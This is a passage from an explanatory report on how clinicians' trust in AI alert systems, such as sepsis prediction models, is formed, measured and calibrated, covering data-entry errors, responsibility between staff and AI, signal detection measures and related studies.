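| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 | Loans that customers couldn't afford | Self | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Self | 45.3 | 55.6 |

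People assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, including when judging themselves. In the first study, though, people paired with an AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people hold the human more responsible because they think an AI has less freedom to choose its actions. In the second study, responsibility rose by an average of 12 points, and perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to justify their earlier judgment.

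The result is surprising because earlier research found that people readily blame algorithms. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of human-AI teams, also describes biases in how people blame AI teammates when they lose a game. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that earlier experiments treated the person and the algorithm as separate, whereas a team prompts people to ask who was in charge. The difference may also come from the measure. Participants divided responsibility between the human and the AI on a single slider, so they could not report blaming both more.

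Of these mistakes, the wrong file numbers are the most like a data-entry error. They created extra work for another team, much as a mistyped value creates extra work for whoever answers the alert. But the participants knew only that the team had assigned the wrong numbers, not which member had. In the nurse's case, at least the nurse knows the cause.

Responsibility is also different from trust. A doctor may hold a nurse responsible for a typing error and still trust the nurse's work, because everyone makes occasional mistakes. The same doctor may stop responding to the software's alerts without holding the software responsible for anything.

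### When the system explains its own errors

Software could explain that a false alarm came from bad data, but people may not welcome the explanation. In *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), 147 people played an online game in which an automated system helped them identify targets in images. After each of five rounds, the system displayed a message blaming its errors on itself, its developers or a third-party algorithm it had used, depending on the group.

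People regarded the system more favourably when it took the blame than when it blamed its developers. The wording affected the trust participants reported, but only the system's reliability clearly affected how many images they gave it to classify. No message in the experiment blamed a user's data entry. A message such as "the nurse entered a wrong value" would give the doctor useful information, but it might sound like an excuse and would blame a colleague in front of the team.

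No published experiment appears to have varied data-entry errors directly and measured their effect on trust. A suitable experiment would show everyone the same false alarm but tell only some of them that a mistyped value had caused it. The researchers could then measure trust separately in the model, the person who typed the value, and the whole system. We can already calculate what the nurse and the doctor should learn from a false alarm, but we need such an experiment to find out what they actually learn.

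### Trust in a colleague, an AI and a team

A doctor who hears about an alert from a nurse has to judge both the nurse and the AI. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers have modelled these two kinds of trust differently. A widely used model of trust between people considers a person's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether they have the other person's interests at heart). Because a machine has no intentions of its own, Lee and See replaced these for automation with performance (how reliably it works), process (how well its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers intended).

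These distinctions help explain what a typing error should change. The doctor might doubt the nurse's accuracy but not their honesty or concern for patients. The doctor might also accept that the model calculated the score correctly but think its process is poor, because it accepts a value that contradicts all the others without prompting anyone to confirm it.

Trust in the team concerns how well the people and the AI perform together. Suppose the nurse in the worked example checks every alert before calling the doctor, removes the 17 caused by wrong entries, and passes on 90% of the remaining true alerts and half of the remaining false ones. The doctor then receives about 29 calls for patients with sepsis and 48 for patients without it, so 37.5% of the calls are right.

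A doctor who has learned that 37.5% of screened alerts are right trusts the nurse and the AI together to the right degree. On a night when nobody screens the alerts, only 22% will be right, and the doctor will overtrust them. Responding is worthwhile at 37.5% if the benefit is more than 1.7 times the burden, but at 22% the benefit has to be more than 3.5 times the burden. The doctor also needs to be told that the nurse's screening stopped 3 of the 32 true alerts, because the doctor never sees those alerts.

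Trust in one part of a team can affect trust in another. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which trust carried over between stages of a task when people could evaluate some stages but not others. A doctor can often tell whether a nurse has summarised a chart accurately but cannot inspect the model's calculation. The nurse's care or haste may therefore make the model seem better or worse than it is.

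Kargarnovin and colleagues cite another review that describes lower trust and weaker shared understanding in teams that include an AI than in all-human teams. Weaker shared understanding would make it harder for the nurse and the doctor to work out whether the data or the model caused a false alarm.

### A model of reported experience

*Enabling Team of Teams* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) extends the Beta model of one person's trust to teams of several people and robots. In the resulting Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model, trust is still α / (α + β), with successes adding to α and failures to β. TIP adds a rule for how a person's trust changes when a colleague reports how much they trust the robot.

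If the colleague's trust is higher than the listener's, the report adds to α:

increase in α = weight of good reports × trust in colleague × (colleague's trust − listener's trust)

If the colleague's trust is lower, the report adds to β:

increase in β = weight of bad reports × trust in colleague × (listener's trust − colleague's trust)

A colleague's report about the AI has more effect when the listener trusts that colleague and when the two disagree strongly. If bad reports carry more weight than good ones, distrust spreads faster than trust.

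Suppose a doctor starts with the same totals as the nurse in the earlier example, α = 6 and β = 4, so the doctor's trust in the AI is 0.60. The doctor trusts the nurse at 0.9, and both kinds of report have a weight of 5.

| What the doctor experiences or hears | Change | Doctor's trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse reports trust of 0.80 | α rises by 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Nurse reports trust of 0.30 | β rises by 1.35 | 0.53 |
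| Doctor sees one false alarm, with a failure weight of 3 | β rises by 3 | 0.46 |
| After that false alarm, nurse reports trust of 0.60 | α rises by 0.62 | 0.49 |

In the last two rows, the doctor's trust falls to 0.46 after an alert caused by a mistyped value, and hearing that the nurse still trusts the AI raises it only to 0.49. If the nurse instead explained the typing error, and the doctor stopped counting the alert against the model, the doctor's trust would return to 0.60. The TIP rule can't account for this explanation because it passes on how much someone trusts the AI but not why.

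The doctor's trust in the whole system should not return to 0.60, because the false alarm is still a failure of that system. A fuller model of trust would need separate totals for the AI, the data and the whole system, so that one event could count against some and not others.

Reports can also make people count the same evidence twice. If the nurse and doctor have seen the same alerts, the nurse's opinion adds little new information, but the rule counts it as further experience. In the example, hearing the nurse report trust of 0.80 ten times would raise the doctor's trust from 0.60 to 0.74, even if neither had seen another alert. A few early mistakes could give an AI a bad reputation on a ward if staff keep repeating stories about them.

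Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model with 15 pairs of people, who each worked with two drones on a search task. The model predicted trust better than a baseline model, which supports the idea that people learn from each other's experience as well as their own. But the experiment was small, and a hospital has many more people, who differ in authority and rarely exchange numerical trust ratings.

### Nurses as messengers in Sepsis Watch

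Duke University Hospital uses an AI model called Sepsis Watch to estimate each hour whether a patient in the emergency department will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. Rapid response nurses, who work elsewhere in the hospital, watch a tablet application that shows each patient as a coloured card. When a card shows high risk or sepsis, a nurse reviews the chart and calls the senior emergency doctor. Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, starting four months after the launch.

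The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did, even after months of calls between the two groups, which suggests that trust does not spread through conversation alone. The groups had seen different evidence. The nurses had received data on the programme's success, and some had seen patients flagged by the model arrive in intensive care. The doctors remembered false alarms and patients with sepsis whom nobody had called about.

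Even a correct call could be useless to a doctor. One doctor said that ordering blood cultures, which test for infection, reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The doctor had already considered infection, so the call added an interruption but no new information. Three of the eight nurses had helped develop the programme, compared with one of the seven doctors, which may explain some of the difference in trust between nurses and doctors.

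Doctors sometimes asked the nurses why the model rated a patient who looked well as high risk, and the nurses could not answer because the application gave no explanation. A nurse may lose some of the doctor's trust for this, even though nobody else on the ward can explain the score either.

Hierarchy also limited what the nurses said to doctors. One told Sandhu, "We're not here to contradict what they're already doing", and added that the doctors knew the patients while the nurse was only looking at a screen. Another said it would be hard to urge a doctor to start antibiotics because the doctors did not know the rapid response nurses or work beside them. A nurse was therefore unlikely to object if a doctor rejected a correct alert.

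This deference is often reasonable, because the doctor has seen the patient and the nurse has not. But a nurse who defers in every disagreement treats them all as questions of clinical judgment, where the doctor has more authority. Whether someone typed a breathing rate correctly is a question of fact, which the person who took the measurement can judge best. At Duke, that person was often not on the call, because the rapid response nurse was reading a record that emergency department staff had filled in.

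Fear of blame also affected the calls. One nurse said some doctors initially worried about a malpractice suit if they decided not to treat a flagged patient who later developed sepsis. A doctor with this fear might treat a patient without trusting the alert, or resent the call for creating a record of the warning. The software had made the doctors feel more responsible for the decision, similar to what Nyilasy and colleagues found in their bank scenarios.

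Having nurses relay the alerts also had advantages. Doctors said a phone call got their attention more reliably than an automatic alert in the electronic record. Nurses learned to group calls about several patients, avoid shift changes and mention details from the chart to show they had reviewed it. Collaboration improved over time. But the nurses sometimes waited for more information before calling, which lost some of the early warning the model was meant to provide.

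### Causes that stay at the bedside

In some units, nurses resolve false alarms before a doctor hears about them. For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (2026), Barry, Purdue and colleagues observed and interviewed 14 staff in an intensive care unit for heart and chest surgery over three days in November 2023. The staff discussed AI that might predict complications such as kidney injury or stroke, but had no prototype to try.

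Nurses on the unit often checked the data behind a problem before notifying doctors. One doctor gave the example of an alarm caused by a disconnected ventilator tube, which a nurse can reconnect without involving the senior doctor. Another doctor said staff should not receive an AI's alert until someone had validated the data.

Having a nurse check alerts first saves doctors time and keeps them from blaming the AI for bad data, but it can hide the data-entry errors from everyone else. In the worked example, the nurse resolves the 17 alerts caused by wrong entries, and the alerts that reach the doctor have a PPV of 25%. If nobody records why those 17 occurred, the hospital will not learn that data entry needs attention. The nurse will keep doing the extra work, and the doctor may overtrust the alerts whenever nobody has time to check them.

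The unit's records could also be out of date. One nurse said staff fell behind with charting when the unit was busy, and a surgeon said nurses might record vital signs only every few hours. A doctor who receives an alert based on old values may find that the patient has already improved. The doctor could reasonably call this a false alarm, while the nurse would know that the alert was correct for the time the vital signs were taken.

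Staff did not always agree on why an AI performed badly. The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool, but the participants rarely used it. Two nurses thought the model confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, because the two can look alike and shock is common on the unit. Another staff member complained that sepsis tools at previous workplaces could rely on data that was hours old. Fixing the first problem would require a model that suits heart patients, while fixing the second would require faster charting. Barry and colleagues did not test these explanations, so the staff may have blamed the model for errors that began in the record.

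Trust on the unit was partly a group judgment. A critical care doctor said that staff would believe a developer's accuracy figures for a while, then decide after a couple of months whether the figures matched their own experience. That experience is spread across many people, each of whom sees only part of what happened. If the doctors see outcomes and the nurses see causes, the group will judge the AI accurately only if they share what they see.

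A nurse who caused a wrong alert by mistyping a value has several reasons not to tell the doctor. Correcting the value takes a few seconds, but finding the doctor takes longer, and the alert may disappear once the value is right. The nurse may think the matter is closed or feel unable to interrupt a senior colleague. Admitting the mistake could also make the doctor trust the nurse less, as happened to the advisor and the technician in the Colorado experiments. People in the bank scenarios accepted more responsibility when they worked with an AI, but they were answering an anonymous survey about an imaginary job, which is much easier than admitting a mistake at work.

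A nurse who passes an alert to a doctor often doesn't find out whether it was right. The doctor may learn that from a blood test after the nurse has moved to another patient. At Duke, some doctors asked for feedback on sepsis cases that they had missed and the model had caught. Those cases would have shown them what the alerts added to their own judgment, which they could not learn from calls about patients they were already treating.

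More feedback would not necessarily raise trust. Khan and Buck describe a second experiment in which 57 people flew a simulated drone and received warnings of possible system failures. Half were told after each warning whether it had been true, and they trusted the system less than the others did. The researchers argue that the lower trust could be useful if it keeps people from relying on the system too much. It was an improvement only if it was closer to the share of warnings that were right.

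## Measuring trust against reliability and correcting the gap

Feedback that lowers trust helps only if trust was too high, so a hospital needs to measure trust in a way that it can compare with the system's reliability. Common measures of trust can give different results. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment gave advice lower ratings when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label had no clear effect on their diagnoses.

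### Questionnaires and ratings

In questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with statements about a system, for instance that it is reliable. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill in using AI, describes a 12-item trust scale that McGrath and colleagues validated for current AI in 2025, along with a three-item version. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

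A busy ward can ask three questions often, but people do not always act as they intend. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research in which reported trust did not reliably predict behaviour. Trust scores and an alert's PPV are also on different scales, so a nurse who scores 5 out of 7 might trust the system too much or too little. *Beyond AI Literacy* concludes that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. Researchers have to check whether the score changes when the system's performance does.

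Trust ratings taken after each case are more sensitive than a questionnaire at the end. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions. After each prediction, participants used sliders to rate their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They also completed a 30-item questionnaire before and after the task. The set of predictions a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings for individual cases, but only 0.2% of the variation in the final questionnaire.

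Participants barely distinguished the three ratings, which had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This is a problem for a theory that separates trust from perceived accuracy, but it matters less for calibration, which researchers could measure by asking staff for the chance that each alert is right. If a nurse's answers average 25% and a quarter of the alerts are true, the nurse's trust is calibrated on average. If the answers average 50% for the true alerts and 17% for the false ones, the nurse can also tell them apart. However, asking after every alert takes time and may make people think harder than they normally would.

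### Following right and wrong advice

Many experiments measure behaviour instead. A participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the first answer differs from the advice and defines three measures:

- Switch rate is how often people change to the AI's answer.
- Over-reliance is how often they change to it when the AI is wrong.
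- Under-reliance is how often they refuse to change when the AI is right.

By these definitions, the dermatologists who assessed skin lesions had a switch rate of about 11%, over-reliance of 14% and under-reliance of 90%. The switch rate alone does not measure how much correct advice they rejected.

These measures leave out every case where the person and the AI agree at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, because the person might have kept the same answer without the AI. But these cases include incorrect reassurance, where the AI confirms the person's mistake, so a study that reports only switching can miss one of the most dangerous errors.

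Papers also define over-reliance differently, which matters when there are more than two possible answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts over-reliance only if the person's first answer was right. The definition in *Adjust for Trust* would also include a pharmacist who switched from one wrong drug to another on the AI's advice.

Counting people's decisions does not show why they made them. As *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes, a typical test changes how trustworthy an AI is and measures how much people rely on it. Such a test cannot distinguish trust in the AI from obedience to a hospital rule.

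### Two teams answering 100 alerts

Staff often haven't formed a judgment when an alert appears, so a hospital cannot count how often alerts change their minds. It can instead compare how often staff act on true alerts with how often they act on false ones. Suppose two teams each receive 100 alerts, of which 25 are true. Team A reviews the patients' charts and chooses 50 alerts to act on. Team B chooses 25 at random.

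| | Team A | Team B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts acted on | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6.25 of 25 (25%) |
| False alerts acted on | 30 of 75 (40%) | 18.75 of 75 (25%) |
| All alerts acted on | 50% | 25% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.1 | 0 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Team B acts on 25% of alerts, which matches the PPV, while Team A acts on 50%. But Team B cannot tell true alerts from false ones, and it does not respond to about 19 of the 25 patients who are in danger. Comparing only the averages would still make Team B look calibrated and Team A too trusting.

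The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true alerts from false ones (discrimination) from a general willingness to act (the criterion). If H is the share of true alerts acted on and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. A negative c means people tend to act, and a positive c means they tend not to.

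*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work for errors. According to the paper, a test that counts only the errors they catch rewards people who are suspicious of everything. Similarly, a hospital that counted only responses to true alerts would reward staff who answered every alert.

The best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of acting. Team A's selection is better than answering every alert if the benefit of answering a true alert is less than nine times the burden of answering a false one. If it is ten times the burden, Team A gains 170 units, and answering everything gains 175. Signal detection theory says people should act when the evidence from the patient passes this threshold:

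minimum likelihood ratio = (false alerts / true alerts) × (burden / benefit)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the alert is true, divided by its probability if the alert is false. With three false alerts for every true one and a benefit ten times the burden, the threshold ratio is 0.3. A team should therefore act even when the chart points moderately towards a false alarm. With Team A's discrimination, the largest gain is 184, which comes from acting on about 24 true alerts and 53 false ones. At these stakes Team A ignores too many alerts, although it looked too trusting when compared with the PPV.

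Both measures need many cases. About one time in 20, Team B would pick at least 10 true alerts by luck, which would give it a d′ of about 0.6 or more. In very small samples, a share is also more likely to be 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. A standard correction adds half a case to the number acted on and one case to the total. A nurse who answered all four true alerts in a month would then have a rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

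To use these formulas, a hospital must find out which unanswered alerts were true. It must separately measure how much staff rely on the absence of an alert, by checking how often they find patients the system missed. Even then, d′ measures the judgment of the people and the AI together. Team A may have chosen well because its members are good at examining patients, whatever they think of the software.

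*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used signal detection to analyse about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people in ten existing datasets. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people had some ability to recognise good advice but were generally reluctant to change their minds.

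### Nurses with very right and very wrong predictions

A study that includes few cases where the AI fails badly can miss a serious weakness, even if it measures discrimination well. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment at Ohio State University that varied how accurate the AI was. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases.

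Participants saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. They reviewed some cases without AI. For others, they also saw the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both. They then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not.

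Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants' ratings were reversed overall, since Morey and colleagues report that they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

An average can hide this. Suppose every prediction either improves performance by 60% or worsens it by 108%, the midpoints of those ranges. If one prediction in ten is misleading, the average improvement is still 43%. The average stays positive until about 36% of predictions are misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve a system that seriously misled its nurses about a third of the time.

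Testing the nurses and the AI separately would also have missed the problem. The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions led participants to get them wrong. From separate tests, it seems natural to expect that people would correct the AI on those cases. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right.

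The notes marking relevant data did little to help, even when that data did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the notes. A less prominent prediction might make it easier for people to notice contrary evidence, but the reported results include no test of this.

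The experiment measured concern rather than treatment, and nearly all the participants were students. It used selected cases, so its results don't show how often such severe failures would happen on a ward. But it does give a good reason to report results separately for right and wrong predictions. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers propose that tests of any safety-critical AI should, at minimum, evaluate people and the AI together and include cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that this is slower and more expensive than testing software alone.

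### How much accuracy better calibration could add

Even if trust is badly calibrated, correcting it may not improve decisions much. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model to estimate the gain. In the model, a person combines their own evidence with the AI's:

combined evidence = own weight × own evidence + AI weight × AI evidence

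The model expresses evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that an answer is right, because independent pieces of evidence can then be added. Trust is the weight a person gives the AI divided by the weight it should have. The weight it should have depends on how far the person recognises that the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. A value of 1 means full weight, and lower values mean undertrust.

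The overlap matters because people may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a nurse puts a patient's odds of sepsis at 3:1, partly because of a fast breathing rate. The AI's evidence would multiply the odds by 4 if it were all new, but a factor of 2 comes from the same breathing rate, so the odds should only double, to 6:1. A nurse who treated all the AI's evidence as new would reach 12:1. If that nurse also gave the AI half weight, they would multiply the odds by the square root of 4 and reach the correct 6:1.

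Undertrust can therefore protect people who fail to notice shared evidence. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the model predicts that a weak AI can make decisions worse than no AI at all if

share of AI's evidence already known > 1 − trust / 2

This happens once the person already knows more than half of the AI's evidence with full trust, or more than three-quarters with half trust. A mistyped breathing rate would be especially damaging here, because a nurse who had read the wrong number in the chart could take an AI alert based on the same number as a second opinion.

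Kong and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone, then saw a response from one of two AI models and gave a final answer. AI help raised accuracy from 61% to 82%, even though workers gave the AI only 28.5% of the ideal weight.

The researchers then simulated better-calibrated trust. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule chose the answer more likely to be right, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question.

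| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with AI, simulated calibration | 87.7% | about 78% |

Calibration added 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o, the stronger model, mainly because the rule followed the model's advice in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule lost 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that the workers could read the weaker model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense, while the rule used only how often the model was right.

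Both the gains and the losses are small beside the 21 points that came from having AI help. They also come from a simulation, so nobody has shown that a course or a new display would produce them. The questions were not medical alerts, and both models are now old. Workers and the AI had little evidence in common (about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8b), so undertrust offered little protection in this experiment. It could offer more in a hospital where the staff and the software read the same chart.

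### Confidence and anomaly warnings

A warning that an output is unreliable should help people know when to doubt the AI. Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, using software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They first interviewed four radiologists and four other doctors about several warnings, including one for X-rays unlike those the model had learned from. The example was a child's X-ray given to a model trained on adults.

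Four of the eight doctors said they disregarded the AI's suggestion because of the warning about unusual input. One called the warning "more of a nuisance than anything", and another had to read it several times. The non-radiologists liked the warnings more, perhaps because they depended more on the AI.

The researchers then tested warnings for very high and very low confidence with 33 radiologists. Each assessed nine X-rays with the warnings and nine without, giving an answer before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The warnings made no detectable difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

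This result is weak evidence against such warnings, because the test gave them little chance to work. The radiologists were already right on about seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence levels. They could see the AI's confidence even without a warning, and a figure of 51% or 99% is obviously unusual. Each comparison also used only two X-rays per radiologist, one with the warning and one without. Radensky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which information about a model's training data made people less likely to follow wrong advice on abnormal images, although it did not improve their overall accuracy.

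In the later pharmacist trial, displaying uncertainty led pharmacists to reject more wrong bottles but also more correct ones. For data-entry errors, a warning about unusual input is more useful than one about low confidence, because it prompts staff to check the record. But it can't detect a wrong value that looks normal, and neither can COMPOSER's method for withholding scores.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

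Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's makes them examine the evidence themselves. Ventura and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which this requirement reduced over-reliance. The requirement may also help preserve skills. AHRQ warns that clinicians who depend on AI for a long time may become worse at doing the task alone.

The drawback is that people may cling to their first answer. In at least two of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, those on deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest, participants answered before they saw the advice. Across all ten datasets, people rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them.

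Berger and colleagues propose a stricter version in which nobody has to judge the advice. A person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method with decisions that people had made without AI. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

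| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person sees advice | Second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right and its answer prevails | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong and its answer is rejected | 80% | 47% |

The method is more accurate because it uses more of the AI's correct answers, but it also lets through more of the AI's mistakes. The second person often makes the same mistake as the AI, just as pharmacists and pill-recognition software tended to miss the same look-alike drugs. By these averages, the tiebreaker settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, compared with 52% for people who saw the advice, but always following the AI would have done at least as well. A hospital that cares most about catching the AI's errors might prefer the older arrangement, despite its lower average accuracy.

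The method required a second person as a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If the rate is about a third, 1,000 cases would require about 330 extra opinions and yield about 44 more correct decisions, or one for every seven or eight opinions. The people who were least accurate alone gained the most from the method, but a poor tiebreaker could leave them worse off than ordinary advice would. Hospitals could therefore reserve experienced staff for the disagreements.

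When software monitors patients all day, nurses could record their judgment at fixed points, such as when a patient arrives or a shift begins. That would also give the hospital an independent record of how worried staff were when the system gave no alert.

### Disclosing known limitations

Telling staff when a system tends to fail is an old idea that takes little effort. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice. In a 2008 military study, people who knew an identification aid's reliability trusted the aid more and relied on it more than people who did not.

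Ventura and colleagues tested disclosure with a current AI. Participants received one of five introductions before assessing the 15 skin lesions. The shortest had no examples, and three others gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions, and both, respectively. The fifth gave both and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's prediction.

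Compared with the shortest introduction, only the introduction with the limitations changed how well participants' ratings matched the AI's performance. The effect appeared in just three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. It did not appear in the questionnaire results once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions had little effect.

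Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. This is not very surprising, because the researchers did not tell them which of the AI's predictions were right, so they could not learn how reliable it was even if they learned how its displays looked.

Ventura and colleagues found that the cases a person received explained far more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did. For the trust ratings, the figures were about 31% and 3%. They conclude that experience matters more than instructions, but part of the difference comes from how they measured calibration. They used the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw, so different cases would change the distance even if every rating stayed the same.

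The participants were members of the public using an imaginary service. Hospital staff may pay more attention to a warning about their own patients. A useful disclosure would specify a situation and what staff should do in it. For example, it could warn staff not to be reassured by the absence of an alert from the Epic sepsis model in the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet.

### Practice with deliberate AI failures

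Practice lets staff experience a failure instead of only reading about it. In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis later.

In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) propose bringing this kind of exercise into hospital simulation, where teams rehearse emergencies on mannequins or with actors. Without any risk to patients, trainers would deliberately expose clinicians to AI errors, watch how their trust changed and teach them to override bad advice. Before the exercise, the team would learn the AI's role and known limits. Afterwards, they would discuss how they had responded when it was wrong.

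Their paper is a proposal and reports no results. It notes that the established checklists for assessing teamwork in simulations do not measure trust calibration or the quality of decisions to override an AI. It also calls for studies that follow trainees into clinical work, because someone who handles a staged failure well may not do so months later on a busy ward.

Such training could easily teach people to distrust everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. In a sepsis exercise, trainers could include correct alerts for patients who look well, and score responses to correct and incorrect alerts separately.

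Which failures a team practises also matters. Nurses who work with a PPV of 25% already see many false alarms, so practising more would teach them little, but they rarely find out about a missed patient or a mistyped value that hid a deterioration. An exercise could give a team the evening chart with a breathing rate of 16, a patient who is visibly breathing much faster, and no alert. Trainers would have to explain afterwards that such failures are far rarer in practice than in the exercise.

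### Reports of local alert accuracy

People can learn from practice how an AI fails, but not how often it fails on their ward. Karraz and Shahin recommend recording how a system performs in the local population, as clinicians encounter it, rather than relying on the developer's validation paper. A regular report could give staff this information so they don't each have to remember hundreds of alerts.

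The report should separate errors in the data from errors in the model. When an alert proves false, a reviewer could check the chart against device readings or with the person who took the measurement, correct any wrong values and rerun the software. If the corrected score falls below the threshold, the data error caused the alert. In the worked example, the report would trace 17 of the 145 alerts to wrong entries. It would also show staff the PPV of 22% for unchecked alerts and show managers how much improving data entry could help.

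Reviewing a random sample of patients without alerts would find very few missed sepsis cases, because only about one in 109 of these patients has sepsis in the worked example. It is easier to start with the 40 patients who had sepsis and identify the 8 who received no alert. A reviewer could then check whether a wrong or missing value kept any of their scores below the threshold.

Hospitals can measure an AI's accuracy most cleanly before staff see any alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes silent deployment, in which the software runs in the background while the hospital compares its output with what happens to patients. Silent deployment delays any benefit from the alerts.

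Once staff respond to alerts, their actions change the outcomes. Suppose early antibiotics stop 4 of the 32 patients with true alerts from meeting the definition of sepsis. The report would show 28 true alerts out of 145, a PPV of 19% instead of 22%, so the system would look less accurate because its alerts had helped patients. To find out whether the alerts help patients, hospitals generally need methods that can establish cause and effect, such as introducing the alerts ward by ward in a random order.

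A report based on too few alerts can also be misleading. If a ward reviews 50 alerts and the true PPV is 22%, chance alone could easily produce a figure anywhere from about 11% to 34%. Estimating the PPV to within 3 percentage points takes about 730 alerts, or roughly 5,000 patients at the alert rate in the worked example. A monthly figure for one ward would mostly reflect chance, so hospitals should combine wards or report over a longer period.

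The evidence for these reports is mostly indirect. In experiments where people learned to judge an AI, they usually saw the right answer after every case, whereas a report gives a summary weeks later. A report would probably do more to correct a general belief that alerts are nearly always wrong than to help a nurse decide about a particular patient.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these practices into legal duties for deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI. Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

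The rule on input data applies more clearly to a hospital using a model on the wrong kind of patient than to a typing error. A breathing rate of 28 entered as 16 is still relevant data, so the rule does not clearly require a hospital to catch the mistake. Deployers must also follow the system's instructions for use, which could set stricter requirements for data entry.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Morey and colleagues object that the article calls for human oversight without examining how AI changes the overseers' decisions. The nurses and students in their experiment had the final say over every rating, but the misleading predictions still made their ratings worse.

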